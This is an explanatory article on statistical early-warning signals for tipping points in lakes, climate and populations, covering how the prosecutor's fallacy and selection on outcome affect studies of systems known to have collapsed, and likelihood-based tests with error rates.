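# The prosecutor's fallacy in early-warning studies that examine only systems that did tip

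## What the warning signals measure, and what the prosecutor's fallacy is

Some lakes, fisheries and parts of the climate stay in one state for a long time and then shift abruptly to another. A clear lake can turn green with algae, or a fish stock can collapse and stay low. Ecologists and climate scientists call such a shift a critical transition, or tipping. Since the 2000s they have looked for warning signals, which are statistics computed from a system's past record whose rise would mean that a transition is near. The two most widely used are the variance, which measures how widely the record fluctuates, and the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before it.

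Much of the evidence for these signals came from historical records chosen because they ended in a collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argued that this choice can itself make the signals look reliable. The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a courtroom mistake about probability. The same worry applies when researchers pick a test of AI systems as an early indicator only after a dangerous capability has appeared.

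### A ball in a flattening valley

The state of a system, such as the amount of algae in a lake, can be pictured as the position of a ball in a valley, with another valley beyond a ridge on one side. Weather and other small disturbances keep pushing the ball away from the valley floor. The floor is a stable state because the ball rolls back to it after each small push.

The landscape changes when an outside condition slowly changes. For example, as a little more fertiliser washes into the lake each year, the valley becomes shallower and the top of the ridge sinks towards the valley floor. At some critical level of fertiliser the two meet, the hollow disappears, and the ball rolls into the next valley. Mathematicians call this point a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation, where a stable state (the floor) and an unstable one (the ridge top) merge and vanish. Undoing the last bit of change does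 not bring the ball back. Conditions usually have to retreat well past the original threshold before the system returns (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*).

The valley flattens before it disappears, so the ball takes longer and longer to roll back from a push of a given size. This is called critical slowing down. Researchers can measure it directly in a tank of microbes by disturbing the microbes and timing their recovery. They can't run that experiment on the Atlantic Ocean, so for systems like it they look for traces of slowing down in ordinary fluctuations.

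A linear model shows what those traces should be. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use it for the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Close to the valley floor,

dX = −αX dt + σ dB.

Here X is the distance from the stable state, α is the strength of the pull back towards it, σ is the size of the random pushes, and B is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of accumulated random steps. Without the random pushes, X would shrink in proportion to exp(−αt), so 1/α measures the recovery time.

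The random pushes add σ² to the variance of X in each unit of time, while the pull removes 2α times whatever variance there is. The two balance when the variance equals σ²/(2α). For the autocorrelation, take two observations a time Δt apart. On average a fraction exp(−αΔt) of the first displacement survives to the second, and that fraction is also the correlation between them. With σ and Δt both set to 1, weakening the pull from α = 1 to α = 0.25 has these effects:

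| Quantity | α = 1 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time, 1/α | 1 | 4 |
| Variance, σ²/(2α) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Autocorrelation, exp(−αΔt) | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The variance quadruples and the autocorrelation more than doubles, although the pushes are exactly as strong as before.

Most of this rise in variance comes late. In the fold model that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use, α equals 2√(A|λ|), where |λ| is the remaining distance to the fold and A is a constant. α therefore falls to a quarter of its starting value only when the remaining distance has shrunk to a sixteenth of its starting value. The variance has risen by only about 41 percent when conditions are halfway to the fold.

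The two signals also don't always rise together. The noise strength σ appears in the formula for the variance but not in the one for the autocorrelation, so rougher weather raises the variance even in a stable system. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that this could cause false alarms wherever the climate is becoming more variable. Dakos, van Nes and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of variance and autocorrelation*, found that the variance can also fall as a system approaches a transition, partly because a system that responds slowly stops following fast fluctuations in its environment. The autocorrelation rose in all their analyses, but such a rise takes more data to detect. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's Atlantic model, at the point where 50 years of data are enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years.

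### Reading a trend from a single record

The formulas assume that α is known, but a researcher usually doesn't know α and has to estimate from a single record whether it is falling. The common method is a moving window. After removing any slow trend in the mean, the researcher computes the variance of, say, the first half of the record, then slides the window forward one observation at a time, recomputing the variance at each step until the window reaches the end. This gives a series showing how the variance changed over time. The same procedure works for the autocorrelation.

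Kendall's tau then summarises whether that new series rises. It compares every pair of values and counts how many pairs go up over time and how many go down:

tau = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / (all pairs).

Suppose four successive windows give variances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. Of the six possible pairs, five rise and one falls (0.7 to 0.6), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for a series that always rises, −1 for one that always falls, and should be near 0 for one without a trend.

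The tau values that a stable system produces depend heavily on the window length. If a record has 1,000 observations and each window covers 500, neighbouring windows share 499 values. Their variances therefore drift up or down together, and a long drift looks like a trend. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured this effect by simulating 400 records of a harvested population under constant conditions. A tau that exceeds 90 percent of the values from these stable systems when windows cover 5 percent of the record exceeds only 60 percent of them when windows cover half. A tau of 0.5 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with what a stable system would produce under the same window length, number of observations and data treatment.

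Too few observations cause the opposite problem, a missed signal. Chen and colleagues also simulated populations under slowly increasing harvest. With 2,000 observations or more, the taus leaned clearly towards positive values, as they should. With 200 or fewer, they spread almost evenly around zero.

### Driven and chance transitions

The ball can also leave the valley without the valley flattening first. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) introduced the field's usual classification of the ways a system can tip. In a driven transition (the paper's "B-tipping"), a slow change in conditions carries the system through a bifurcation. In a chance transition ("N-tipping"), the valley keeps its shape and a run of random pushes happens to take the ball over the ridge.

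The theory predicts a warning signal only for driven transitions. If conditions are constant, the system's stability doesn't change, so α is constant, and so are the variance, σ²/(2α), and the autocorrelation, exp(−αΔt). Even for driven transitions, the theory requires conditions to drift much more slowly than the system recovers. A sudden shock such as a megafire, or a change in conditions too fast for the system to follow, can also tip it without any slowing down.

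Chance transitions are rare in a deep valley, but how rare depends very steeply on the noise. In the fold model, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the average waiting time for one as

(π/√|λ|) × exp(8|λ|^(3/2) / (3σ²)).

When |λ| = 0.25 (α = 1 with A = 1) and σ² = 0.05, the average wait is about 4,900 recovery times. Doubling σ² to 0.1 cuts it to about 176. A lake manager watching one system for a decade might reasonably ignore the possibility of a chance collapse when σ² = 0.05. Someone searching thousands of years of climate history, or hundreds of populations, for examples of collapse should expect to find a few that happened by chance.

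The two mechanisms can also act together. As a driven system nears the fold, its valley gets shallower, so a chance escape before the fold becomes likely. In the Atlantic model, λ moves from about −2.7 to 0. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculate that, with a 50-year window, the variance is a usable signal only while λ is between about −1.2 and −0.4. Earlier, the rise in variance is too small to distinguish from the baseline, and later, the average wait for a chance transition is shorter than the window.

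It can be hard to tell which mechanism caused a past event. Greenland ice cores record a series of abrupt climate changes during the last glacial period, the Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, analysed a high-resolution core, ruled out a bifurcation and concluded that the events were noise-induced, with "very limited predictability". Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in their review *Early warning signals*, point out that a later analysis by other researchers reached the opposite conclusion.

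That review also includes cases where slowing down and sudden collapse do not occur together. In one model of a prey population with chaotic dynamics, the variance falls as predation approaches the level that wipes the prey out. In a model of grazing, both variance and autocorrelation rise as grazing increases, but the population declines smoothly and there is no threshold. So a warning signal can be absent before a transition or appear without one, even with plenty of data and no statistical mistakes. The reliability of the signals is therefore an empirical question, which makes the choice of evidence important.

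### People v. Collins

The best-known example of the fallacy is *People v. Collins*, a 1968 Supreme Court of California case. In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description, but neither witness could firmly identify both of them.

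At the trial the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities of independent events multiply. The prosecutor then supplied figures for six characteristics (one car in ten is partly yellow, one man in four has a moustache, and so on) and multiplied them to get one chance in 12 million that any couple would have all six. The jury was meant to infer that the chance the Collinses were innocent was also one in 12 million, and it convicted them both.

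Malcolm Collins appealed, and the court reversed the judgment. It objected that the prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures, and that the characteristics were plainly not independent, since men with beards tend to have moustaches. Its more lasting criticism was that the figure of one in 12 million would not have proved guilt even if it had been correct. That figure is the probability that a random couple fits the description, but the number of couples who fit also depends on how many couples there are. In an appendix, the court assumed that one such couple exists, since the witnesses had seen it, and calculated the chance that at least one more does. That chance approaches (e − 2)/(e − 1), or about 42 percent, as the number of couples who could have been at the scene approaches 12 million.

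Write E for the evidence and I for innocence. The prosecutor had an estimate of P(E | I), the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent. The jury needed P(I | E), the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / P(E).

Before any evidence, P(I) is close to 1 for a couple picked at random, so P(I | E) is roughly P(E | I) divided by P(E). P(E), the probability that a random couple fits the description, is tiny. Dividing one tiny number by another can give a large one, so a small P(E | I) does not make P(I | E) small. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) gives a simpler example. In a city of two million people, 200 have red hair and brown eyes, and a witness says that a thief had both. An innocent resident has about a one in 10,000 chance of matching. But if the match is the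 only evidence against a man, and the thief is one of the 200, the chance that he is innocent is 199 in 200.

Thompson and Schumann (1987) coined the term "prosecutor's fallacy" in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, after an experienced prosecutor explained to one of them how to calculate the probability of guilt. The prosecutor reasoned that if the culprit and the defendant share a blood type found in 10 percent of people, the defendant is 90 percent likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann then gave students a robbery case with a matching hair. Of 72 students who read that there was a 2 percent chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, 16 put the probability of guilt at exactly 98 percent. Another 72 read that 2 percent of people would match, or 20,000 in a city of a million, and only three gave that answer.

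### The rates that describe a warning signal

The same two probabilities apply to warning signals. Suppose a researcher raises an alarm whenever Kendall's tau exceeds some threshold. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of systems approaching a transition that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of systems not approaching one that also set it off. The base rate is the share of all systems, with or without an alarm, that are approaching a transition. "Approaching" needs a time limit because, as *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) observes, a prediction that a lake will tip at some unspecified date can never turn out wrong.

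Lowering the threshold detects more of the systems approaching a tipping point but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

In an invented example, three systems approaching a transition have taus of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and three stable systems have taus of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. A threshold of 0.4 gives a detection rate of two thirds and a false-positive rate of one third. Raising the threshold to 0.55 removes the false alarm without lowering the detection rate. The AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen approaching system scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. The approaching system scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is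 0.78.

This calculation does not use the base rate, so a signal with an excellent ROC curve can still give mostly false alarms if very few of the monitored systems are close to tipping.

### Two errors under one name

When ecologists speak of the prosecutor's fallacy they often mean two different mistakes, and an argument against one need not touch the other.

One mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy itself. A researcher finds that a signal rose beforehand in most of the systems that collapsed, which gives an estimate of P(signal | tipped). A manager whose lake shows a rising signal then concludes that the lake will probably tip, but that is a claim about P(tipping | signal). To calculate the second probability from the first, the manager also needs the false-positive rate and the base rate of tipping. Neither can be estimated from a collection made up only of collapses, however carefully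 the researcher analysed each record.

The other mistake is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended in collapse and forgetting that this choice changes what the chosen records look like. For example, if 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, about 31 of them will end with five heads in a row. In those 31 sequences, the share of heads averages one half over the first five tosses and is 100 percent over the last five. The coin seems to have developed a bias towards heads, but only because the sequences were chosen by how they ended.

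Boettiger and Hastings focus on this second mistake, although their paper's title names the first. In their courtroom analogy, a driven transition is "guilty" and a chance transition is "innocent". An innocent system has a constant α, and its fluctuations usually follow the formulas above. But just before a chance collapse, an unlucky run of pushes takes the system to the ridge. During that run, successive values resemble each other and stray far from the average. As a moving window slides into the run, the measured autocorrelation and variance can rise even though nothing has slowed down. Boettiger and Hastings tested this on simulated populations that collapsed by chance.

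The first mistake is to misread a detection rate that may be accurate. The second can make the rate itself wrong, because chance collapses are counted as cases where the signal correctly detected a loss of stability. Adding systems that did not collapse supplies the missing false-positive rate but may not correct the second mistake, because ordinary stretches of a stable record do not contain the last run of pushes before a chance collapse. Comparing these stretches with records cut off just before a collapse could give a signal an AUC well above 0.5 even if every collapse in the collection had happened by chance.

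## 2006 to 2011: evidence from records known to end in a collapse

### A simulated lake

The case for rising variance began with a computer model, in which the researchers knew that a collapse was coming because they had built it in. Carpenter and Brock (2006), in *Rising variance*, simulated a lake that receives phosphorus from the surrounding farmland. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, later reused the model and set out its parts. Fertiliser builds up in the soil, some of its phosphorus washes into the water, and some of that sinks into the sediment. Without the random terms, the amount of phosphorus in the water, X, changes at the rate

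dX/dt = cU − (s + h)X + rM × X^q / (m^q + X^q).

Here cU is the inflow from the soil, (s + h)X is the loss through sinking and outflow, and the last term is phosphorus returning from the sediment, which holds an amount M. This return flow is negligible while X is far below m and reaches half its maximum when X equals m. With the values for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, m is 2.4 grams per square metre. Near that level, extra phosphorus in the water causes the sediment to release more, and the lake turns green.

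The lake model also has irregular inflows and wind that stirs up the sediment, so its variance could rise for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Carpenter and Brock tested whether the approach to the threshold would still be visible. They fitted a simple time-series model to the simulated phosphorus record and tracked how widely the observations scattered around its predictions. The standard deviation rose about a decade before the lake shifted, and they could detect the rise without detailed knowledge of how the lake worked.

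A decade of warning may be too little time to act. Contamin and Ellison slightly modified the model and calculated that even a manager who could intervene quickly and forcefully would need at least 20 years' warning to keep the probability of a shift below 5 percent. More noise weakened all six signals they compared.

### Eight ancient climate shifts

A simulation shows that a signal can work, but not that it appears in nature. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, looked for it in the geological record, where by their account nobody had yet found significant slowing down before a real shift. They took eight events:

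- the change from a tropical "greenhouse" Earth to one with ice caps, about 34 million years ago
- the ends of the last four glaciations
- the Bølling–Allerød transition, an abrupt change about 15,000 years ago
- the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold relapse that ended about 11,600 years ago
- the change of North Africa from savanna to desert, about 5,000 years ago.

The records were indirect measures of climate from sediment and ice cores, such as the carbonate content of Pacific mud.

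Dakos and colleagues chose events that climate scientists widely regarded as significant shifts and for which someone had proposed a self-reinforcing mechanism. They state that they did not preselect events using their own preliminary results, which rules out cherry-picking records in which the signal had turned up. But they still selected on the outcome, because they chose every record for having ended in a shift.

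They cut each record off just before the shift, judging the point by eye and erring on the early side. Successive values during the shift resemble each other closely, so including them would raise the autocorrelation artificially. Next they interpolated the data to equal time steps and subtracted a smoothed curve (a Gaussian kernel average) to remove slow trends. They then computed the autocorrelation in a moving window half as long as the record and summarised its trend with Kendall's tau.

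All eight taus were positive. To see how often such values would arise without any slowing down, the researchers used three methods, each generating 1,000 artificial records for every real one. The first drew values from the real record in random order, the second preserved its frequency spectrum, and the third used a stable linear process with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. The last column below gives the share of records from the linear process whose tau was at least as high as the real record's.

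| Shift | Data points before it | Tau | Artificial records with a tau at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of greenhouse Earth | 462 | 0.83 | 1.1% |
| End of the last glaciation | 513 | 0.80 | 2.1% |
| End of the Younger Dryas | 2,111 | 0.69 | 5.5% |
| North Africa turns to desert | 30 | 0.59 | 9.1% |
| End of glaciation, 334,000 years ago | 100 | 0.52 | 12.5% |
| End of glaciation, 242,000 years ago | 122 | 0.43 | 23.4% |
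| Bølling–Allerød transition | 132 | 0.27 | 33.2% |
| End of glaciation, 135,000 years ago | 150 | 0.17 | 38.6% |

For the glaciation that ended 242,000 years ago, the ordinary significance test for tau gives a probability below one in 10,000, because it ignores the overlap between windows. Comparing the trend with those in artificial records gives a probability of almost one in four. Dakos and colleagues accepted that about half of the eight trends could be due to chance.

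They therefore also tested the eight records together with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln P over all the records, where P is the probability in the last column. If none of the records had a real trend, the sum would rarely be large. The combined probability was below 0.003 whichever type of artificial record they used. This result comes mostly from the three long records at the top of the table. The other five alone give a combined probability of about 0.10.

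Several checks supported the result. In the three longest records, the rise persisted under most choices of window length and smoothing. It also persisted without interpolation, though tau fell from 0.83 to 0.50 for the greenhouse Earth and from 0.69 to 0.34 for the Younger Dryas. Three climate models pushed slowly across a known threshold produced taus between 0.87 and 0.91.

None of this addresses how the records were selected. The artificial records represent ordinary stretches of a stable climate, so they lack the unusual run of random disturbances that precedes a chance transition. Cutting the real records by eye removes the visible jump but may leave the start of such a run. The study also used only stretches of the cores that were followed by a shift, so it could not estimate a false-positive rate for real climate data.

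### From eight records to a general method

In their 2009 *Nature* review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Marten Scheffer, Dakos and eight other researchers reported that similar signals precede abrupt changes in very different systems. Besides the climate shifts, they cited rising variance in brain activity minutes before an epileptic seizure and characteristic patterns of vegetation before land turns to desert. They concluded that the signals could help judge whether a transition is becoming more likely where there is already reason to suspect one.

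The review listed causes of false alarms and missed signals, and it called for reliable tests of whether a rise is significant. But it summarised the climate study as finding a significant increase in autocorrelation in all eight cases, and omitted the qualification that about half could be due to chance.

The review also used the signals as evidence about causes. It suggested that many kinds of transition may all be related to bifurcations, because the same signals appear before them. Dakos and colleagues had likewise presented their trends as independent evidence that past climate shifts involved tipping points. Both papers were inferring P(driven transition | signal) from P(signal | driven transition). That inference depends on how often the signal also appears before chance transitions, which neither paper had measured.

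Ecologists also used records of known transitions. *Increased spatial variance accompanies reorganization of two continental shelf ecosystems*, from 2008, analyzed trawl surveys that spanned one transition in the Gulf of Alaska and another on the Scotian Shelf, off eastern Canada. In both places, the ratio of cod to their prey varied more from one location to another around the time of the transition.

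Expectations for practical use also grew. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) warned in a press release that human influence is too fast to leave records long enough for judging the climate as a whole, but added that the method might be "readily applicable" to certain parts of it. By the time of Lenton's (2011) review, researchers had reported slowing down before abrupt transitions in both climate models and ancient climate data.

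### Why researchers studied known collapses

Researchers had good reasons to start with known collapses. Large collapses are rare, and nobody can repeat an ice age under controlled conditions. A researcher monitoring randomly chosen lakes might not see one tip in an entire career.

Known collapses also tested the theory to some extent. The prediction that systems slow down before a bifurcation was older than the climate study, so the ancient records could have contradicted it. If autocorrelation had fallen before most of the eight shifts, few people would have kept recommending it as a warning. A medical test that misses most known patients isn't worth trying on healthy people, and a set of collapses is similarly a reasonable place to check whether a signal can detect them at all.

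How strongly these records tested the theory depends on how a missing signal would have been interpreted. The 2009 review gave several reasons why a signal might be absent before a real transition, including data that were too sparse and a rare extreme event that tipped the system while its stability stayed the same. Both are sensible, but there is usually no independent way to tell whether they apply to an event thousands or millions of years ago. Researchers can then count a rise in the signal as support for the theory and attribute the absence of a rise to a different kind of event.

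### An early doubt about the ice-core record

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) aligned the Dansgaard–Oeschger events in the Greenland record (17 according to their text, 25 according to a figure caption) by starting date and computed both early-warning signals in a moving window before each one. No event showed a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation. They took this as strong evidence that the events were chance transitions, not as evidence against the theory behind the signals. Their one other piece of evidence was that the waiting times between events fit an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of an event didn't depend on how long ago the last one happened.

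Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated a system with two stable states to check that their method could have found a signal. In one run, conditions moved steadily towards a bifurcation over 900 time units, and the variance and autocorrelation both rose before the jump, the variance more clearly. In another run, they held conditions constant, waited for a chance jump, and then examined the 900 time units before it. Neither signal rose, a result they regarded as obvious. But they showed only one such run, which is too few to estimate how often a signal rises before chance jumps.

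Ditlevsen and Johnsen also objected to the 2008 climate study because it relied on autocorrelation alone. In the linear model, the variance divided by the recovery time equals σ²/2. If the noise strength σ is constant, so is this ratio, and variance and autocorrelation have to rise together. If the recovery rate α falls from 1 to 0.25, for example, the variance can stay level only if σ² also happens to fall to a quarter of its former value. They considered such a coincidence implausible and called conclusions drawn from only one of the signals invalid.

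Requiring both signals guards against false alarms from rougher weather, but it would miss driven transitions in which the variance falls. It also doesn't correct for selecting records by their outcome, because the unlucky run of fluctuations before a chance transition can raise both signals at once.

### Two experiments with controls

Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by causing the deterioration themselves. In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) gradually reduced the food supply of some laboratory populations of *Daphnia* (water fleas) and kept the environment of a reference group constant. Four statistical signals showed the approaching bifurcation up to 110 days ahead, or about eight generations. Two indices that combined several signals did better.

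Besides catching false alarms, the reference populations helped separate the effects of the falling food supply from those of temporary changes in the populations. These changes were already under way before the food supply began to fall, and they disturbed the statistics. When Drake and Griffen looked only at the deteriorating populations, they found the warnings harder to detect. Someone with a record of a single declining population could not have separated the two effects. The experiment did not settle how reliable a warning from one record is, and *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common signals can have severe error rates.

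Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, ran a similar test on an entire lake. Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan are separated by an earthen dike. At the start, small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, which held only about 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 42 more in three batches during 2008 and 2009. They expected the bass to eat or scare off the small fish, letting larger zooplankton spread and graze down the algae. They left Paul Lake alone as a reference and monitored both lakes daily for three summers.

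The bass bred in 2009, and by August 2010 Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its numbers of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll, a measure of algae. The researchers computed the warning signals from daily chlorophyll readings in 28-day windows. During much of 2009 and the first part of 2010, the variance was far higher in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake, and for several weeks in each year Peter Lake's autocorrelation was close to 1. The signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

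Comparison with Paul Lake helps rule out the weather, the most obvious alternative explanation. A stormy summer would have disturbed both lakes, but only Peter Lake showed the signals. In each of the three summers before the experiment, Peter Lake's chlorophyll had varied less relative to its average than Paul Lake's, so the signals did not arise simply because Peter Lake was the more variable of the two. A statistical test also rejected a linear process as the explanation for the fluctuations in Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not for those in Paul Lake (p = 0.184).

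The experiment has limits, some of which Carpenter and colleagues pointed out. They deliberately created ideal conditions for detecting a signal, with slow change and very frequent measurements. The signals appeared while the food web was already reorganising, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change. Bass also already dominated Paul Lake, as they were coming to dominate Peter Lake. Paul Lake could therefore show how the weather affected a neighbouring lake, but not how a lake full of small fish would have behaved without the added bass.

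### What a control adds

In both experiments, the researchers chose which systems to expose to worsening conditions before anyone knew what would happen to them, so a chance collapse could not enter the study merely because it was a collapse. They also knew that conditions had changed, which is the point in dispute for an ancient climate shift. If a signal had failed to appear, they could not so easily have explained its absence by deciding afterwards that the transition was of another kind.

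The untreated systems show whether the signal would have risen anyway, which a historical record that ends in a collapse cannot show. This comparison works only if the untreated systems are similar to the treated ones, nobody changes their conditions, and researchers measure both groups over the same period with the same methods.

The more controls a study has, the more precisely it can estimate the false-positive rate. Replicated laboratory populations make such an estimate possible, at least for water fleas in a laboratory. A single reference lake gives very little information about the rate, because a signal that raises false alarms in half of all stable lakes would still have a 50% chance of raising none in that lake.

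## May 2012: a likelihood test that reports its own error rates

A historical record that ends in a collapse has no control, so researchers have to estimate the false-positive rate another way. In May 2012, five months before their paper on the prosecutor's fallacy, Boettiger and Hastings proposed using simulations. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* fits two models to the same record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards a fold. Simulating both models then shows how often a researcher would mistake one kind of system for the other, given a record of that length and noisiness.

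### Problems with trends in a moving window

In theory, the variance of a lake at a given moment is the variance across many copies of the lake at that moment. There is only one lake, so researchers treat a window of neighbouring times as the copies. This works only if the lake behaves the same way throughout the window, yet researchers are looking for evidence that its behaviour is changing. A shorter window leaves less time for the behaviour to change but gives noisier estimates. No rule fixes the length of the window or how far successive windows should overlap, and published studies differ on both.

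More seriously, the standard significance test for Kendall's tau ignores the overlap between windows. Sampling a lake every hour instead of every day produces many more windows and a much smaller p-value, even if the lake is stable. With enough data, the test finds a significant trend in almost any record. *Warning signals vs model choice*, a January 2011 entry in Boettiger's online research notebook, describes significant trends in almost every simulated record that had no real warning signal.

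Some researchers compared tau with its values in shuffled copies of the record. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation that even a stable lake has, so the copies represent a stable system poorly. Boettiger and Hastings thought a comparison with a stable linear process was more promising. Dakos and colleagues had used such a process as one of their three comparisons.

They also blamed the neglect of false alarms on the habit of testing signals mainly on systems known to be approaching a transition.

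### A stable model and a drifting model

The stable model is the linear one from the theory of slowing down, with a valley floor at θ:

dX = α(θ − X) dt + σ dB.

The drifting model starts from the standard equation for a fold,

dx/dt = r − (x − θ)².

While r is positive, the valley floor is at θ + √r and the ridge top at θ − √r. They meet when r reaches zero. Boettiger and Hastings let r fall at a constant rate m, so that r = r₀ − mt and the fold arrives at time r₀/m. Close to the valley floor, the pull back towards it has strength 2√r. Adding random pushes gives

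dX = 2√r (φ − X) dt + σ√φ dB, with φ = θ + √r.

The factor √φ appears because random births and deaths cause larger fluctuations in a larger population. We can drop it for outside disturbances, such as weather. If m is zero, r and φ stay constant and the drifting model becomes the stable one. Looking for a warning signal therefore means asking whether the record is good evidence that m is above zero.

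Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. Both models give a probability for each observation based on the one before. In the stable model, if the current value is x, the value after a gap Δt has a normal distribution with

mean = θ + (x − θ) exp(−αΔt)

variance = σ²/(2α) × (1 − exp(−2αΔt)).

The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities. In the drifting model the pull changes during each gap, so a computer has to work out the mean and variance numerically.

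Suppose θ is 0, σ is 1, and the record goes from 1 to 1.2 in one time unit. With a strong pull (α = 1), the expected next value is 0.37, and the probability density at 1.2 is 0.27. With a weak pull (α = 0.25), the expected value is 0.78 and the density is 0.40, so the weak pull fits this pair better. If many such pairs occur late in a record and few occur early, the drifting model will fit better, because it can combine a strong pull at the start with a weak one at the end. The calculation needs no window and works with observations at irregular intervals.

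### From the deviance to the error rates

The deviance measures how much better the drifting model fits:

deviance = 2 × (log likelihood of drifting model − log likelihood of stable model).

The deviance can't be negative, because the drifting model with m set to zero is the stable model. Even a stable lake will usually give a deviance somewhat above zero, since a little drift helps to fit the noise. So the researcher needs to know how large a deviance a stable lake can produce.

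A common shortcut is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for each parameter it estimates. The drifting model has one extra parameter, so it has the better AIC score whenever the deviance exceeds 2. Boettiger and Hastings rejected this shortcut because AIC is a tool for describing data without overfitting. It doesn't give the probability of a false alarm or a missed transition, and it can't be used to determine how much data would be enough. Under the usual large-sample approximation, a useless extra parameter produces a deviance above 2 about 16 percent of the time, but the approximation may not hold for short records.

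Their alternative has four steps:

1. Fit both models to the real record and calculate the deviance.
2. Simulate 500 records from the fitted stable model and 500 from the fitted drifting model, each as long as the real one.
3. Fit both models to every simulated record, which takes 2,000 fits, and calculate 1,000 deviances.
4. Compare the 500 deviances from stable records with the 500 from drifting records.

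A record of this kind can separate stability from drift if the two sets of deviances barely overlap, but not if they overlap heavily, whatever the deviance for the real data. The two sets also give an ROC curve for an alarm raised whenever the deviance exceeds some threshold.

Boettiger and Hastings preferred the whole curve to a single test at the 5 percent level. They argued that the usual emphasis on avoiding false positives is dangerous here because it implies that missing a catastrophe is better than raising a false alarm.

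### Results for three records

The first record came from a computer simulation of a population in an increasingly toxic environment, with random individual births and deaths, sampled 40 times. The second came from Drake and Griffen's experiment and had 16 observations of a *Daphnia* population in a laboratory vessel (a chemostat) labelled H6, taken while conditions deteriorated. The third was an Antarctic ice-core record of 121 points leading up to the end of a glaciation. Its number and length match the glaciation that ended 242,000 years ago, for which Dakos and colleagues had found a trend that could easily have been due to chance.

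The deviances were 5.1 for the simulation, 6.0 for the chemostat and 83.9 for the glaciation. The drifting model would have the lower AIC in all three cases. But raw deviances aren't comparable between records, because they tend to grow with the number of observations.

To compare the likelihood test with the usual method, Boettiger and Hastings also computed Kendall's tau for the variance of every simulated record, using windows half as long as the record. These were the results:

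| Record | Detection rate at 5% false positives: variance | Detection rate at 5% false positives: likelihood | False-positive rate at 90% detection: variance | False-positive rate at 90% detection: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Chemostat | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

A signal that detects 5 percent of drifting systems while raising false alarms in 5 percent of stable ones contains no information. Variance did no better than such a signal on the chemostat and the glaciation. The tau values from both stable and drifting records spread over almost the whole possible range. In another simulation of a stable population, autocorrelation rose by chance with a tau of 0.7.

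The likelihood test did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the simulation at 90 percent detection, where the variance gave slightly fewer false alarms (49 percent against 55). With only 500 simulated records of each kind, sampling error could explain much of that gap. Even the likelihood test was unreliable on the two shorter records. A manager using it to catch 90 percent of deteriorating populations from records like the chemostat's would also raise an alarm for about a third of the stable ones.

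### Three reasons to discount the table

The comparison favours the likelihood test by design. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that when two hypotheses are fully specified, no test has a higher detection rate than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate. The lemma doesn't strictly apply here because Boettiger and Hastings had to estimate the parameters, but they simulated the records from the same models that their test fits, so it would have been surprising if the test had done much worse than the alternatives.

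They called this a "best-case scenario" for both methods, which makes the result for variance more damaging. The simulated drifting records satisfied the theory behind rising variance, but the trend in variance still failed on two records out of three. They tried only one window length, and another might have helped.

The simulated population partly addresses the charge of favouritism, because it came from a nonlinear model with random births and deaths instead of smooth noise. Boettiger and Hastings presented it as evidence that their method still works when its assumptions are violated. But the error rates in the table come from 1,000 further records that they simulated from the fitted models, so the more realistic population model affected those rates only through one set of parameter estimates.

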